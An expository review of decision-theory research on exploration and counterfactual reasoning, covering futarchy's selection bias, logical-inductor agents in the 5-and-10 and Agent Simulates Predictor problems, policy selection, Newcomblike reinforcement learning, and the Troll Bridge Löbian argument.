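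Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices in these markets give conditional expectations, but a decision-maker needs counterfactual ones. If a company's board fires its chief executive, that may be a sign of other trouble at the company, so a low share price conditional on the firing doesn't show that the firing would do harm.

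Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which has a 59 percent chance of being the case, or always lands tails. People can buy a contract on each coin that pays $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

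Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a contract on coin B is worth more if traders may learn before the end how B lands. If they learn that B always lands heads, the contract's price rises, the organizer flips B, and buyers win. If they learn that it always lands tails, the price falls and buyers get their money back. Any price below $1 is therefore a good deal for someone who expects traders to find out. Bolton Bailey tried a version of this with real bidders, who bid far more for B than for A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads.

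In that experiment, the organizer revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed, and the final prices showed which coin was better. Dynomight then described a version in which each day is equally likely to bring the truth about B or the end of trading. Let p be a fair price for B. Half the time, trading ends first and the contract pays 59 cents on average. Otherwise, the truth comes out first, and the buyer has a 59 percent chance of winning $1 and a 41 percent chance of getting p back. So p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41p), which gives about 74 cents. If trading ends first, the organizer flips B even though A is better. The error can be much larger than one percentage point. If B had only a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, its fair price would be about 62 cents, still higher than A's.

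Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can fix the problem if bets are void whenever the price ends below some threshold. Two people who disagree only about what would happen when bets are void expect the same return, so they bid the same. The proof by Chen and colleagues that every option needs some chance of being chosen relies on nearly the same observation.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both versions of the coin example are badly biased, but he considers this a known and avoidable problem. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list it as "decision selection bias". He says it arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and someone uses that information to decide. His remedy is to let people with inside information trade and to announce the decision just before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain,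 each day can have its own market with "wait" as a third option.

Hanson also accepts that random decisions solve the problem, though he thinks they are expensive. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals the market would have accepted, since randomly cancelling a change is usually cheaper than randomly making one. This is ε-exploration of only one option, rejection. It gives good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but Hanson acknowledges that estimates of what happens with it may still be biased. Proposals the market rejects also have no chance of adoption, so bets on their results are still void.

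Another design covers both options. The organizer cancels all bets 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise makes the decision at random. Because the choice is random whenever the bets count, the prices estimate what each option would cause. But traders have little reason to study a question when their bets on it will almost certainly be canceled. One suggested solution is to run a thousand such markets at once and cancel all but one, so that traders can use the same money in all of them.

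A reader of Dynomight's post argued that the bias matters less than the coin example suggests. Traders can safely overpay for an unlikely option because the bet will probably be void, but they lose that protection once the price is high enough for the option to be chosen. The reader concluded that the market may misprice unlikely options even if it usually picks the best one. Dynomight's example shows that the market doesn't always pick the best option when information may still arrive.

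The same reader suspected that someone rich enough could make a decision market choose a bad option without losing money, because bets on the better option would never pay out. Hanson's rules on timing and inside information don't prevent this. If other traders have enough money, they can bid up the better option until it wins and then collect. In Garrabrant's example they can't afford to, so the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

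## When others predict the agent but not its exploration (2017–2021)

Forced exploration bankrupts the rich trader, but all its results come from rounds in which nobody expected the action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) illustrate why this matters with an example about self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Suppose a company has a car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so the company makes all its cars careful. Other drivers then learn that these cars never take risks and start cutting them off. Trips now take much longer than the experiment suggested, because it only measured careful driving on days when other drivers didn't know to expect it.

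### A payoff that depends on the prediction

Garrabrant's more serious objection to ε-exploration, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, is a case of this kind. Each day the agent takes either $5 or $10 and also receives $100q, where q is the probability that its own logical inductor gave to its taking the $5. Taking the $5 therefore pays 5 + 100q dollars, and taking the $10 pays 10 + 100q.

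1. Suppose the agent has a habit of taking the $5. Then q is close to 1, and the agent earns about $105 a day.
2. One day it explores and takes the $10. The inductor couldn't foresee this, so q is still close to 1, and the agent earns about $110.
3. After enough of these trials, the agent learns that the $10 pays more, and starts taking it every day.
4. The traders notice the new habit, q falls towards 0, and the payoff falls to about $10.
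5. When the agent now explores by taking the $5, it earns about $5, so it has no reason to go back.

The agent has given up $95 a day to gain $5. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent knows q, a price in its own market, before it acts, and on any day taking the $10 pays $5 more. The agent has learned from exploration to reason like CDT, which treats the prediction as already settled. Garrabrant describes the problem as basically Newcomb's, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent.

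If the predictor could foresee exploration, taking the $5 while exploring would earn $105 and taking the $10 would earn only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5 instead.

The same slide happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both players start by cooperating, which earns each 2 with the payoffs used earlier. When the agent defects at random, the imitator doesn't predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect, the imitator learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1. If the agent then tries cooperating, the imitator doesn't predict that either and still defects, so the agent gets 0.

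### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, considers one repair, which is to have the agent explore in a pattern that others can easily work out. In Garrabrant's example, if others predicted the agent's choice, taking $5 would earn $105 and taking $10 would earn $10, which are the payoffs the agent needs to know.

The agent can work out the pattern too. On a day when it knows it will take the $10, taking the $5 has a probability near zero, so a rich trader can again distort the agent's conditional expectation for the $5 without losing money. The exploration therefore has to be predictable to everyone except the agent.

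An agent whose actions are predictable also learns the wrong strategy in games. An opponent who knows that the agent will cooperate today does best by defecting, so the agent earns 0 when it predictably cooperates and 1 when it predictably defects, and it learns to defect. It can't learn to randomize either, even in a game like rock-paper-scissors where it should, because it only sees what each action earns when the opponent has predicted that action.

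*Predictable Exploration* therefore proposes exploring over policies instead of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such policy, called NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the other player's. If the margin is 0.01, an opponent who sees that the agent is playing NicerBot today gets 1.02 on average by always defecting, 2 by always cooperating, and 2.01 by cooperating 99 percent of the time. The opponent does best by cooperating almost always, so the agent finds that NicerBot earns a high payoff and starts playing it on ordinary rounds. Two NicerBots each try to be slightly more cooperative than the other, so they end up cooperating.

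This depends on the opponent. An agent that uses a logical inductor with ordinary ε-exploration would defect against NicerBot, for the reasons Garrabrant gave. A shrewder opponent might also defect, to teach the agent that the NicerBot policy does badly, and start cooperating only when the agent tries a more generous policy. One reader replied that NicerBot isn't exploitable in any strong sense, since it won't cooperate with a player it expects to defect. That limits the agent's losses in a single round, but an opponent can still shape what the agent learns. By 2019, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* had concluded that choosing policies that encourage others to cooperate doesn't solve coordination problems without further conceptual breakthroughs.

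Another reader explained the appeal of policies in terms of logical links between the agent and its surroundings. Exploration and the chicken rule both make the agent hard to predict. They cut every link they can, and the agent then counts whatever still varies with its action as an effect of that action. Being unpredictable helps against an opponent who wants to outguess the agent, but hurts when the agent would gain from others understanding it. An agent that chooses a policy predictably can handle both cases, because the policy itself may be easy or hard to predict.

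### A predictor that the agent can simulate

An agent can do worse because it is cleverer than its predictor. In the puzzle Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent facing Newcomb's Problem has enough computing power to run the predictor's program and learn its prediction. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher on the puzzle and works through Slepnev's formal version.

The agent goes through the possible payoffs in descending order, starting at $1,001,000. For each one, it searches all the proofs in PA for a proof that some action yields that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor has less computing power, so it checks only proofs up to some length, but it uses standard set theory, which proves that PA is sound. It fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

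1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it step by step and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and that taking one pays nothing, so the agent takes both.
4. Set theory has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

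The agent gets $1,000. It does well if it and the predictor swap theories and search limits, so that the predictor searches all the proofs of PA and the agent checks a limited number of proofs in set theory. The agent can't finish the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. It therefore proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

A commenter noted that the failure may be partly reasonable. The agent's theory, PA, can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so one could argue that the agent has no reason to trust the prediction and should take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box would pay nothing, but not that it would pay $1,000,000.

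### Letting an earlier stage choose the policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) combined exploration over policies with a way to hide the exploration from the agent but from no one else. A logical inductor improves its prices in stages, so an agent can make its main decision at an early stage and leave the details for later. To act in round n, the agent takes three steps.

1. It runs the inductor to a stage f(n) that is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n.
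2. It uses the prices at that stage to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that reads the prices at stage n and outputs an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, except in exploratory rounds, when it picks one at random.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n and does what the policy dictates.

The random choices come from a calculation that the market at the early stage f(n) can't predict but that anyone with more computing time can reproduce. The market at that stage therefore gets good data about every policy, and other players can see which policy is in use.

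In Garrabrant's example, the payoff uses the inductor's probability from stage n, when the inductor can compute what the early stage chose. An exploratory policy of taking the $5 earns about $105 and one of taking the $10 earns about $10, so the agent learns to take the $5.

If the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor runs an inductor to some stage between f(n) and n, it cannot follow everything the agent computes, but it can reproduce the agent's choice of policy. A policy of taking one box therefore gets the million. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of taking one box is at least 95 percent, the early stage learns to choose a policy that takes one box just over 95 percent of the time. The agent's extra computing power no longer hurts it, because the policy chosen at the early stage already determines how that power will be used.

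The same method handles the second obstacle in Garrabrant's post. Each day the agent learns a random bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes $5 or $10. When b is 1, it also gets $100 times the probability that a powerful predictor assigns to it taking the $5 if b were 0. Once the agent knows b, it always prefers the $10. If b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and if b is 1, its choice doesn't change what it would have done if b were 0. So it earns $10 every day. The policy "take $5 if b is 0 and $10 if b is 1" earns $5 on half the days and $110 on the other half, an average of $57.50. A stage that doesn't yet know b can choose this policy for its higher average. Garrabrant thinks such problems are common. For example, people with no secret to keep may refuse to answer a question so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one.

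Proof-based agents have no obvious counterpart to this method. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, discussing Agent Simulates Predictor, pointed out that an agent could take one box by ending its search early enough that the predictor could still prove what it would do. However, the agent would have to decide when to stop, and it would need to stop early enough for the predictor to follow it but late enough to verify that the predictor makes no mistakes. The bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that the agent can do both. A logical inductor can avoid this problem because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger theory.

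### How early is early enough

The early stage must come late enough for the market's prices to support a sensible choice, but before they reflect the facts that would spoil it. The method doesn't determine which stage to use, which is why Demski calls it "a dirty trick". If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, the policy for round one million comes from a market that has run for only 14 stages. The agent wouldn't use the prices from stage 1,000 until a round whose number has 435 digits. A faster-growing f gives the agent better judgment sooner, but the method then covers fewer of the cases in which the agent should decide before it learns too much.

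One of Demski's examples shows how early this might have to be. A creator builds an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to never existing. An agent that knows it exists has no reason to plant, so the method works only if the early stage doesn't yet know whether the creator built the agent.

Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that the trade-off remains, because extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also let a less informed stage make silly decisions. A stage is too early if the agent has not yet learned enough, and too late if it has learned too much. Soto concluded that nobody can solve the problem in general without already knowing which information the agent should use. This seems right, and it means someone has to choose f for the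 particular world the agent will face. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also reports that the method probably fails on Troll Bridge, whatever f is.

### Trials that never take place

A perfect predictor can stop exploration from producing any result. In the Parfit's Hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. To make this a learning problem, suppose it happens repeatedly, paying costs her $100, and a day in the desert costs her $10,000 instead of her life.

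The hitchhiker has always paid, and decides not to pay the next time she is in town, to see what happens. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. Because she still hasn't tried not paying, she keeps the plan, and the driver leaves her there again the next day. In this problem, called Stuck Exploration, she can't carry out the trial until she reaches town, and the driver won't take her there while she plans to do it.

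She can escape by tying the trial to a specific round. If she plans not to pay in round 50 only, she spends that round in the desert and gets a ride in round 51. But she still hasn't learned what not paying does, because she pays every time she reaches town. A learner that reasons like EDT could infer from this pattern that someone is predicting it. AIXI would notice something odd, but it can't directly connect the bad round with what it would have done in town, because it models itself as outside its environment. Exploring over policies avoids this problem. She can then use the result of round 50 to score the policy "don't pay in town" at −$10,000, even though she never had the chance to act on it.

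### What ordinary reinforcement learners converge to

The agents in Garrabrant's and Demski's examples reason about their own code, which few practical learners do. Bell and colleagues studied how standard reinforcement learning performs on the same kind of problem. They define a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and the next situation may depend on the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it takes each action) as well as on the action it takes. Their learners are value-based, like Q-learning, and increasingly favor the action with the highest estimated value.

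In their version of Newcomb's Problem, an agent that takes one box with probability x earns an average of 10x when it takes one box and 10x + 5 when it takes both. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 a round, while always taking both earns 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward when the agent follows that policy. The proof requires that the learner become greedy in the limit and that, if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. Suppose such a learner settled on taking one box. Its estimates would approach 10 for one box and 15 for both, so it would switch to taking both. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, so the learner can't converge to the best policy.

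Exploration rules out the best policy. If the learner stops exploring, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and it can settle on any single action, including taking one box. Stopping too soon causes lock-in in ordinary bandit problems, but here it can leave the learner with a good choice.

The theorem covers only learners whose policies settle, and a learner can do well without settling. Suppose a learner scores each option by its average reward so far, explores 1 percent of the time, and starts with a habit of taking one box. An exploratory round with both boxes usually earns 15 and lifts the average for that option above 10, so the learner switches. The new habit earns only about 5 a round, so the average soon drops below 10 and the learner switches back. This cycle repeats forever, with the learner taking one box about 98 percent of the time. It does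 well because its averages don't distinguish the act of taking one box from the habit of doing so. If it starts with a habit of taking both boxes, the same scoring method keeps it there.

When rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but learners may fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a problem popularized by Gibbard and Harper, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted his policy and is waiting in the city where it expects him. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-exploring learner always gives nearly all the probability to one city, so it can never settle on this policy.

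A softmax learner is more likely to choose an action the higher its estimated value, and it favors the best action more strongly as a "temperature" parameter falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of Death in Damascus in which being caught in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability two thirds. They ran it at least 20,000 times at each cooling rate and found that it converges reliably to this policy if the temperature falls slowly enough.

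Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each action with probability 1/3. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to this policy, its experience pushes it away. They proved that the learner almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always played rock would always draw and earn 0. But paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, so exploration leads the learner to switch, and the opponent follows. Mixing the three moves evenly is ratifiable but earns −3 a round on average. In five runs with ε at 0.01, learners cycled between the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and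 colleagues have not proved that the cycling continues forever.

Bell and colleagues don't conclude that value-based learning is useless in such environments. Most real problems depend only partly on the learner's policy, and some of these learners find the best mixture in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. Bell and colleagues also point to earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies. Such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest conditional expectation among those they consider, so they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the convergence results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small bandit and Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case among several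 hypotheses. For larger problems, an agent would need to predict the value of policies it has never tried, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that is.

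## Troll Bridge for agents that weigh risks and explore (2018–2019)

At the troll's bridge, an agent's payoff depends on its reason for crossing, whereas in the problems that Garrabrant and Bell and colleagues studied, it depends on what others expect the agent to do. In the pure-logic version, the agent acts only on payoffs it can prove, and it doesn't cross because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that a natural version of an agent that weighs risks also refuses to cross, even though such an agent shouldn't need a proof and could cross if it thought an explosion was unlikely. Demski also argues that exploration doesn't fix this problem.

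### Refusing a tiny risk

This agent gives every sentence of PA a probability, which is 0 if PA refutes the sentence, 1 if PA proves it, and something in between otherwise. No real program could do this, since it would have to identify every theorem of PA. The agent chooses as follows.

- Line 1: if P(cross) = 0, cross.
- Line 2: otherwise, if P(don't cross) = 0, take the stream.
- Line 3: otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, or the stream if the two are equal.

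The first two lines are a chicken rule. They also keep the agent from dividing by zero at line 3. Crossing safely is worth +10, taking the stream 0, and an explosion −10, as before. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses at line 1. This can happen only if PA is inconsistent, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't cross, it could also prove from line 1 that the agent does.

Let C be "the agent crosses" and U its payoff. The following reasoning takes place inside PA.

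1. Suppose PA proves C → U = −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Line 2 leads to the stream, so the agent crossed at line 1 or line 3.
3. At line 3, the agent would have expected −10 from crossing, because it is certain of whatever PA proves, and 0 from the stream. It would have taken the stream. So it crossed at line 1.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

So if PA proves C → U = −10, then C → U = −10 is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and takes the stream. Lines 1 and 2 never apply, because PA is sound.

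The proof works for a loss of any size, even 0.000001, because it requires only that the explosion be worse than the stream. With a loss that small, crossing would be a good bet even for an agent that put the chance of an explosion at 99.9999 percent.

The agent may think that PA is almost certainly consistent, and so that line 1 almost certainly doesn't apply. But it also knows that it would cross only if line 1 applied. If it gives that a one-in-a-million chance, it gives crossing the same chance, and it expects the bridge to explode in all of those cases. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which would take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it, makes a similar inference. Demski could excuse the proof-based agent's refusal to cross, but he regards the risk-weighing agent's refusal as an outright mistake.

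One reader objected that an agent with limited knowledge of logic doesn't need a proof to cross, because a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99 percent chance of success should be enough. Demski replied that such an agent still becomes certain of anything it sees proved, so it only has to find this proof eventually, not know every theorem of PA. He also considered an agent that crosses when the two expectations are equal. If the troll treats a tie as another dumb reason for crossing, the proof still works.

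### From the chicken rule to random exploration

The agent would be safe if it crossed, but Demski expects that making it try will fail, because he sees random exploration as closely related to the chicken rule. He connects the two through a chain of four rules.

- If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action.
- If it gives an action probability zero, it takes that action.
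- If it gives an action a probability below ε, it takes that action.
- It takes each action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules are identical for the agent above, which gives probability zero to refuted sentences and to no others. The third extends the same treatment to actions whose conditional expectations are defined but unreliable. *Musings on Exploration* explains that they are unreliable because a conditional expectation divides by the probability of the action, which magnifies errors. If the action has a probability of 1 percent, the division turns an error of 0.01 into an error of 1.

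The third and fourth rules differ mainly in their source of randomness. The third, Garrabrant's version of ε-exploration, uses the agent's own probabilities, while the fourth uses an outside source, such as a coin. The chicken rule lets the agent reason about every action, and exploration gives it experience of each one.

Demski's troll punishes an agent for crossing the bridge for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea. An exploring agent sometimes crosses because of a coin toss, so the troll for that agent blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore or PA is inconsistent.

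The exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In a small fraction of rounds it explores, meaning it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. In all other rounds it follows the three lines above, except that it breaks ties at random. For any round, it can reason as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing in this round gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. PA also proves that the stream gives 0. The agent knows both results, so it expects less from crossing than from the stream, unless PA is inconsistent. In that case, P(cross) = 0.
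3. The agent therefore didn't cross because crossing looked better. It crossed because it was exploring or because P(cross) = 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing gives −10.

Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing gives −10, and the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

A less powerful agent, which needs time to find proofs, could do well until it finds this one. Suppose it explores in 2 percent of rounds and crosses in all the others. It then crosses safely in 98 percent of rounds and loses the bridge in 1 percent, so its crossings earn 9.8 on average. Once it accepts the proof, it crosses only in that 1 percent of rounds, and every crossing ends in an explosion, so its experience from then on agrees with the proof.

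### Logical inductors at the bridge

Demski claims that a logical inductor with ε-exploration behaves this way. It may cross for a long time, repeatedly earning +10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, but eventually it finds the argument and stops crossing. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof because it is more complicated than the others.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* contains an earlier sketch, based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas, which Demski hadn't checked in detail. Suppose that by some late round a proof that crossing is bad is available to the inductor, and the agent crosses anyway. Either the agent is exploring, or the inductor's prices make crossing look better. But the prices come to agree with the available proofs, so in a late enough round the agent must be exploring, and the bridge explodes. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make crossing bad, and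 by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists. Choosing a policy at an early stage of the market only delays this, because that stage also moves forward as the rounds go by and eventually reaches the proof.

The weak step is the claim that prices follow proofs closely enough. A reader of the sketch suggested testing it on a market where a trader with 90 percent of the starting money trades to make the agent cross. If that trader can keep the price of a safe crossing high after a proof of disaster appears, the agent crosses anyway, the bridge holds, and the argument fails. Demski replied that some markets raise a sentence's price to 100 percent as soon as a proof appears, which would ruin such a trader at once. He expected ordinary logical inductors to behave similarly, but admitted that the difference might block the proof.

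*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) followed up this exchange and found a loophole in the ordinary inductor. A logical inductor limits a trader's orders to what it can afford to lose. But once a theorem is public, buying shares in it carries no risk, so the limit disappears. A poor trader can wait for the proof and then place an order large enough to overwhelm the rich one. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore stop the agent from crossing by choice, as the Löbian argument requires.

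The loophole also affects Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, in which a rich trader keeps the agent taking the $5 forever. If a proof appears that the $10 pays $10, a poor trader can use it to overwhelm the rich trader, and the agent takes the $10. *Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that the usual argument for different logical inductors settling on different bills is invalid. It conjectures instead that any logical inductor could end up with either bill, given a suitable order of proofs.

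### A trader that holds the bridge open

The repair in *Passing Troll Bridge* limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, even when the trade carries no risk, and adds a wealthy trader, called the enforcer, that always bets on crossing.

In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1, the stream 0.5 and an explosion 0. The enforcer starts buying bets on a safe crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and it commits all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer's money lasts, the agent crosses because it expects at least 0.505 from crossing, more than the stream's 0.5.

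The enforcer's bets are also profitable on average. If one crossing in a hundred is exploratory, a 51-cent bet returns 99 cents on average. Traders who bet against the bridge lose what the enforcer gains. The enforcer could lose money early on in a run of exploratory rounds, but if it starts with enough, it will probably never run out.

This blocks the Löbian argument at the step that links proof to action. Even if someone published a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, no trader could use it to place an unlimited bet, so the enforcer could keep the agent crossing and the bridge would hold.

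The argument is incomplete. It assumes that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game against a much richer opponent will most likely never become as rich as that opponent. The author is extremely confident of this but hasn't proved it. The argument also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings. Otherwise, the enforcer could go broke while waiting for its winnings. This problem doesn't arise if the result of each round reaches the market immediately.

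The limit on trades also means that the market is no longer a logical inductor in the strict sense, because some efficient traders can exploit it by betting rapidly growing amounts on sentences that are already settled. The author argues that all the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold, since their proofs need only traders that bet modestly.

A more serious weakness is that the designer has to choose the enforcer, and so has to know beforehand that crossing is right. The limit would also protect a rich trader that bets against the bridge. Its bets would be void whenever the agent took the stream and would win whenever the agent explored and the troll blew up the bridge. The repair therefore makes it possible for the agent to cross, but whether it does depends on which trader starts out rich. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects a proper one not to need exploration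 steps.

### Belief that falls short of proof

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* reports a remark by Eisenstat that suggests another way to avoid the problem. Löb's theorem fails if □S means "S has a probability of at least 0.95" instead of "PA proves S".

*Comparing Payor and Löb* offers the intuition that a person can think her beliefs about a subject are very probably accurate without thinking any particular claim about it is likely. Suppose an agent knows it assigns a 10 percent probability to rain tomorrow. It can safely accept "if I assign rain a probability of at least 95 percent, it will rain", since the condition is false. But if Löb's theorem applied to probabilities, accepting this sentence would force the agent to expect rain.

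The proof of the theorem breaks down because it chains several inferences. If PA proves A and "if A, then B", it also proves B. But an agent that gives each of the first two sentences a probability of 95 percent may give B as little as 90 percent, and the loss grows with each step. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing that the same kind of agent avoids a related obstacle, which had troubled researchers who wanted logical agents to prove that their own actions would meet some standard.

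Eisenstat's remark doesn't help the agents above, because their argument is about provability in PA and they become certain of anything they see proved. It might help an agent that always keeps some doubt about proofs. If such an agent assigns 99 percent probability to "crossing leads to an explosion", up to 1 percent is left for crossing safely. If the agent rarely crosses, this could be most of the probability it assigns to crossing at all, so crossing might still look good.

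In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes repairs of this kind as reasoning logically "but with some looseness". He grants that looseness can block the proof, but he finds it unprincipled. An agent that underprices a proved sentence is giving away money, so by ordinary standards it should follow logic more closely, but doing so makes its decision at the bridge worse. Nothing in the theory of belief explains why it should stay loose in this one case. He still thinks the approach is worth pursuing, especially if someone can find a better reason for the looseness.

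Another reader proposed that the agent stop thinking. People might tell themselves that they are generally reasonable, cross the bridge, and never work through the proof. An agent could have a special action for dropping a line of thought, or it could restore its beliefs to an earlier state after an unwelcome discovery.

Demski replied that the agent would need to know when to stop. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but its early beliefs are the least reliable. Policy selection involves the same trade-off when it chooses a stage of the market.

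He also gave an example against restoring earlier beliefs. Someone rewards the agent for one action and punishes it for any other, but only if the agent realizes that this arrangement exists. An agent that realizes this and then erases the thought no longer knows how to earn the reward, so it acts as usual and gets punished.

### A better Smoking Lesion

The agent in the probabilistic version actually uses EDT, so Demski's comparison with the Smoking Lesion now bears directly on that theory.

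In both the Smoking Lesion problem and Troll Bridge, the agent avoids an action because it would be a sign of a hidden fault, even though avoiding the action doesn't fix the fault. Giving up cigarettes doesn't remove a lesion, and taking the stream instead of the bridge doesn't make Peano arithmetic (PA) consistent.

Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with the original problem's setup. In a well-known reply to the original, defenders of EDT argue that if the lesion works by causing a craving, a person who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette, so EDT gives them no reason not to smoke.

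The agent at the bridge can't use this answer, because it would have to know before choosing that line 1 doesn't apply. To know that, it would have to know that PA doesn't refute crossing, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Being nearly sure isn't enough either, because crossing would still show that line 1 applied after all. Demski, who has often defended EDT against objections like the Smoking Lesion, says his defences don't work here.

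### Whether the troll is fair

*Musings on Exploration* discusses the version in which the troll punishes exploration. It calls the problem unfair and argues that someone could design a similar troll for almost any learner. If the learner sometimes acts at random, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses at random. If the learner adds a bonus for the information an action would provide, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is above some threshold. If the learner occasionally returns to neglected actions, the troll blows up the bridge on those occasions. A learner that starts with a low estimate of the bridge's value can then settle on the stream permanently. People might do no better against a troll that punished anyone who crossed because they wanted to try something unusual.

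The post compares exploration to a randomized controlled trial, which reveals what an action causes because chance alone determines who receives the treatment. The troll sabotages these trials. The post argues that nobody should demand that a method work well where a condition it depends on fails.

Thompson sampling can also fail on Troll Bridge, though it at first seemed to be an exception because it has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. A reader objected that the learner still randomizes. The author replied that the troll needs to distinguish two reasons for crossing and that Thompson sampling has only one, but conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the learner's highest-ranked action. Against this troll, a learner that is 90 percent sure crossing is bad would cross in about one round in ten and be blown up each time.

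Demski agrees that it is unfair for a troll to punish an ordinary learner for exploring. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he uses two tests to distinguish such cases from the real Troll Bridge.

The first is whether the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't, because it keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic. If it starts out expecting −1 from crossing, it crosses only when it explores, and its estimate sinks towards −10. This is unfortunate, but Demski finds nothing wrong with the learner's reasoning, since anyone whose hand gets burned every time should stop putting it in the fire. He would also find nothing wrong with a logical agent that stayed off the bridge because it thought PA was probably inconsistent.

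A harsher troll can make every ordinary learner fail by also punishing anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings. No learner can build this record, because the first crossing always ends in an explosion. Demski's second test is therefore whether the agent seems to have a way out. Against the harsher troll it has none, so refusing to cross is sensible. In the original Troll Bridge, an agent that just crossed would be fine.

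The second test relies on intuition, and a defender of the agent could dispute it. A different agent could cross safely, but this one, following its own rule, would cross only if its logic had failed.

The definition of a "dumb reason" is also open to dispute. One reader described a troll that blows up the bridge under any agent that crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. The usual argument then seems to trap nearly any agent, however it evaluates its options. Demski answered that this example assumes agents should evaluate actions by what they can prove, which is the point in dispute. In his view, an example counts against a decision theory only if the theory's supporters would agree that the reason for crossing is bad.

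Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based decision theory consider the problem unfair, because they think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that it controls whether PA is consistent. He thinks whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

### Whether the agent is right about itself

Another reader of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent, arguing that it draws the same conclusion from its code as an onlooker would and is "reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is". The reader added that an agent that acted only when it was sure of its own consistency would never do anything, but attributed this to its search for a certainty that doesn't exist rather than to a mistake in its reasoning.

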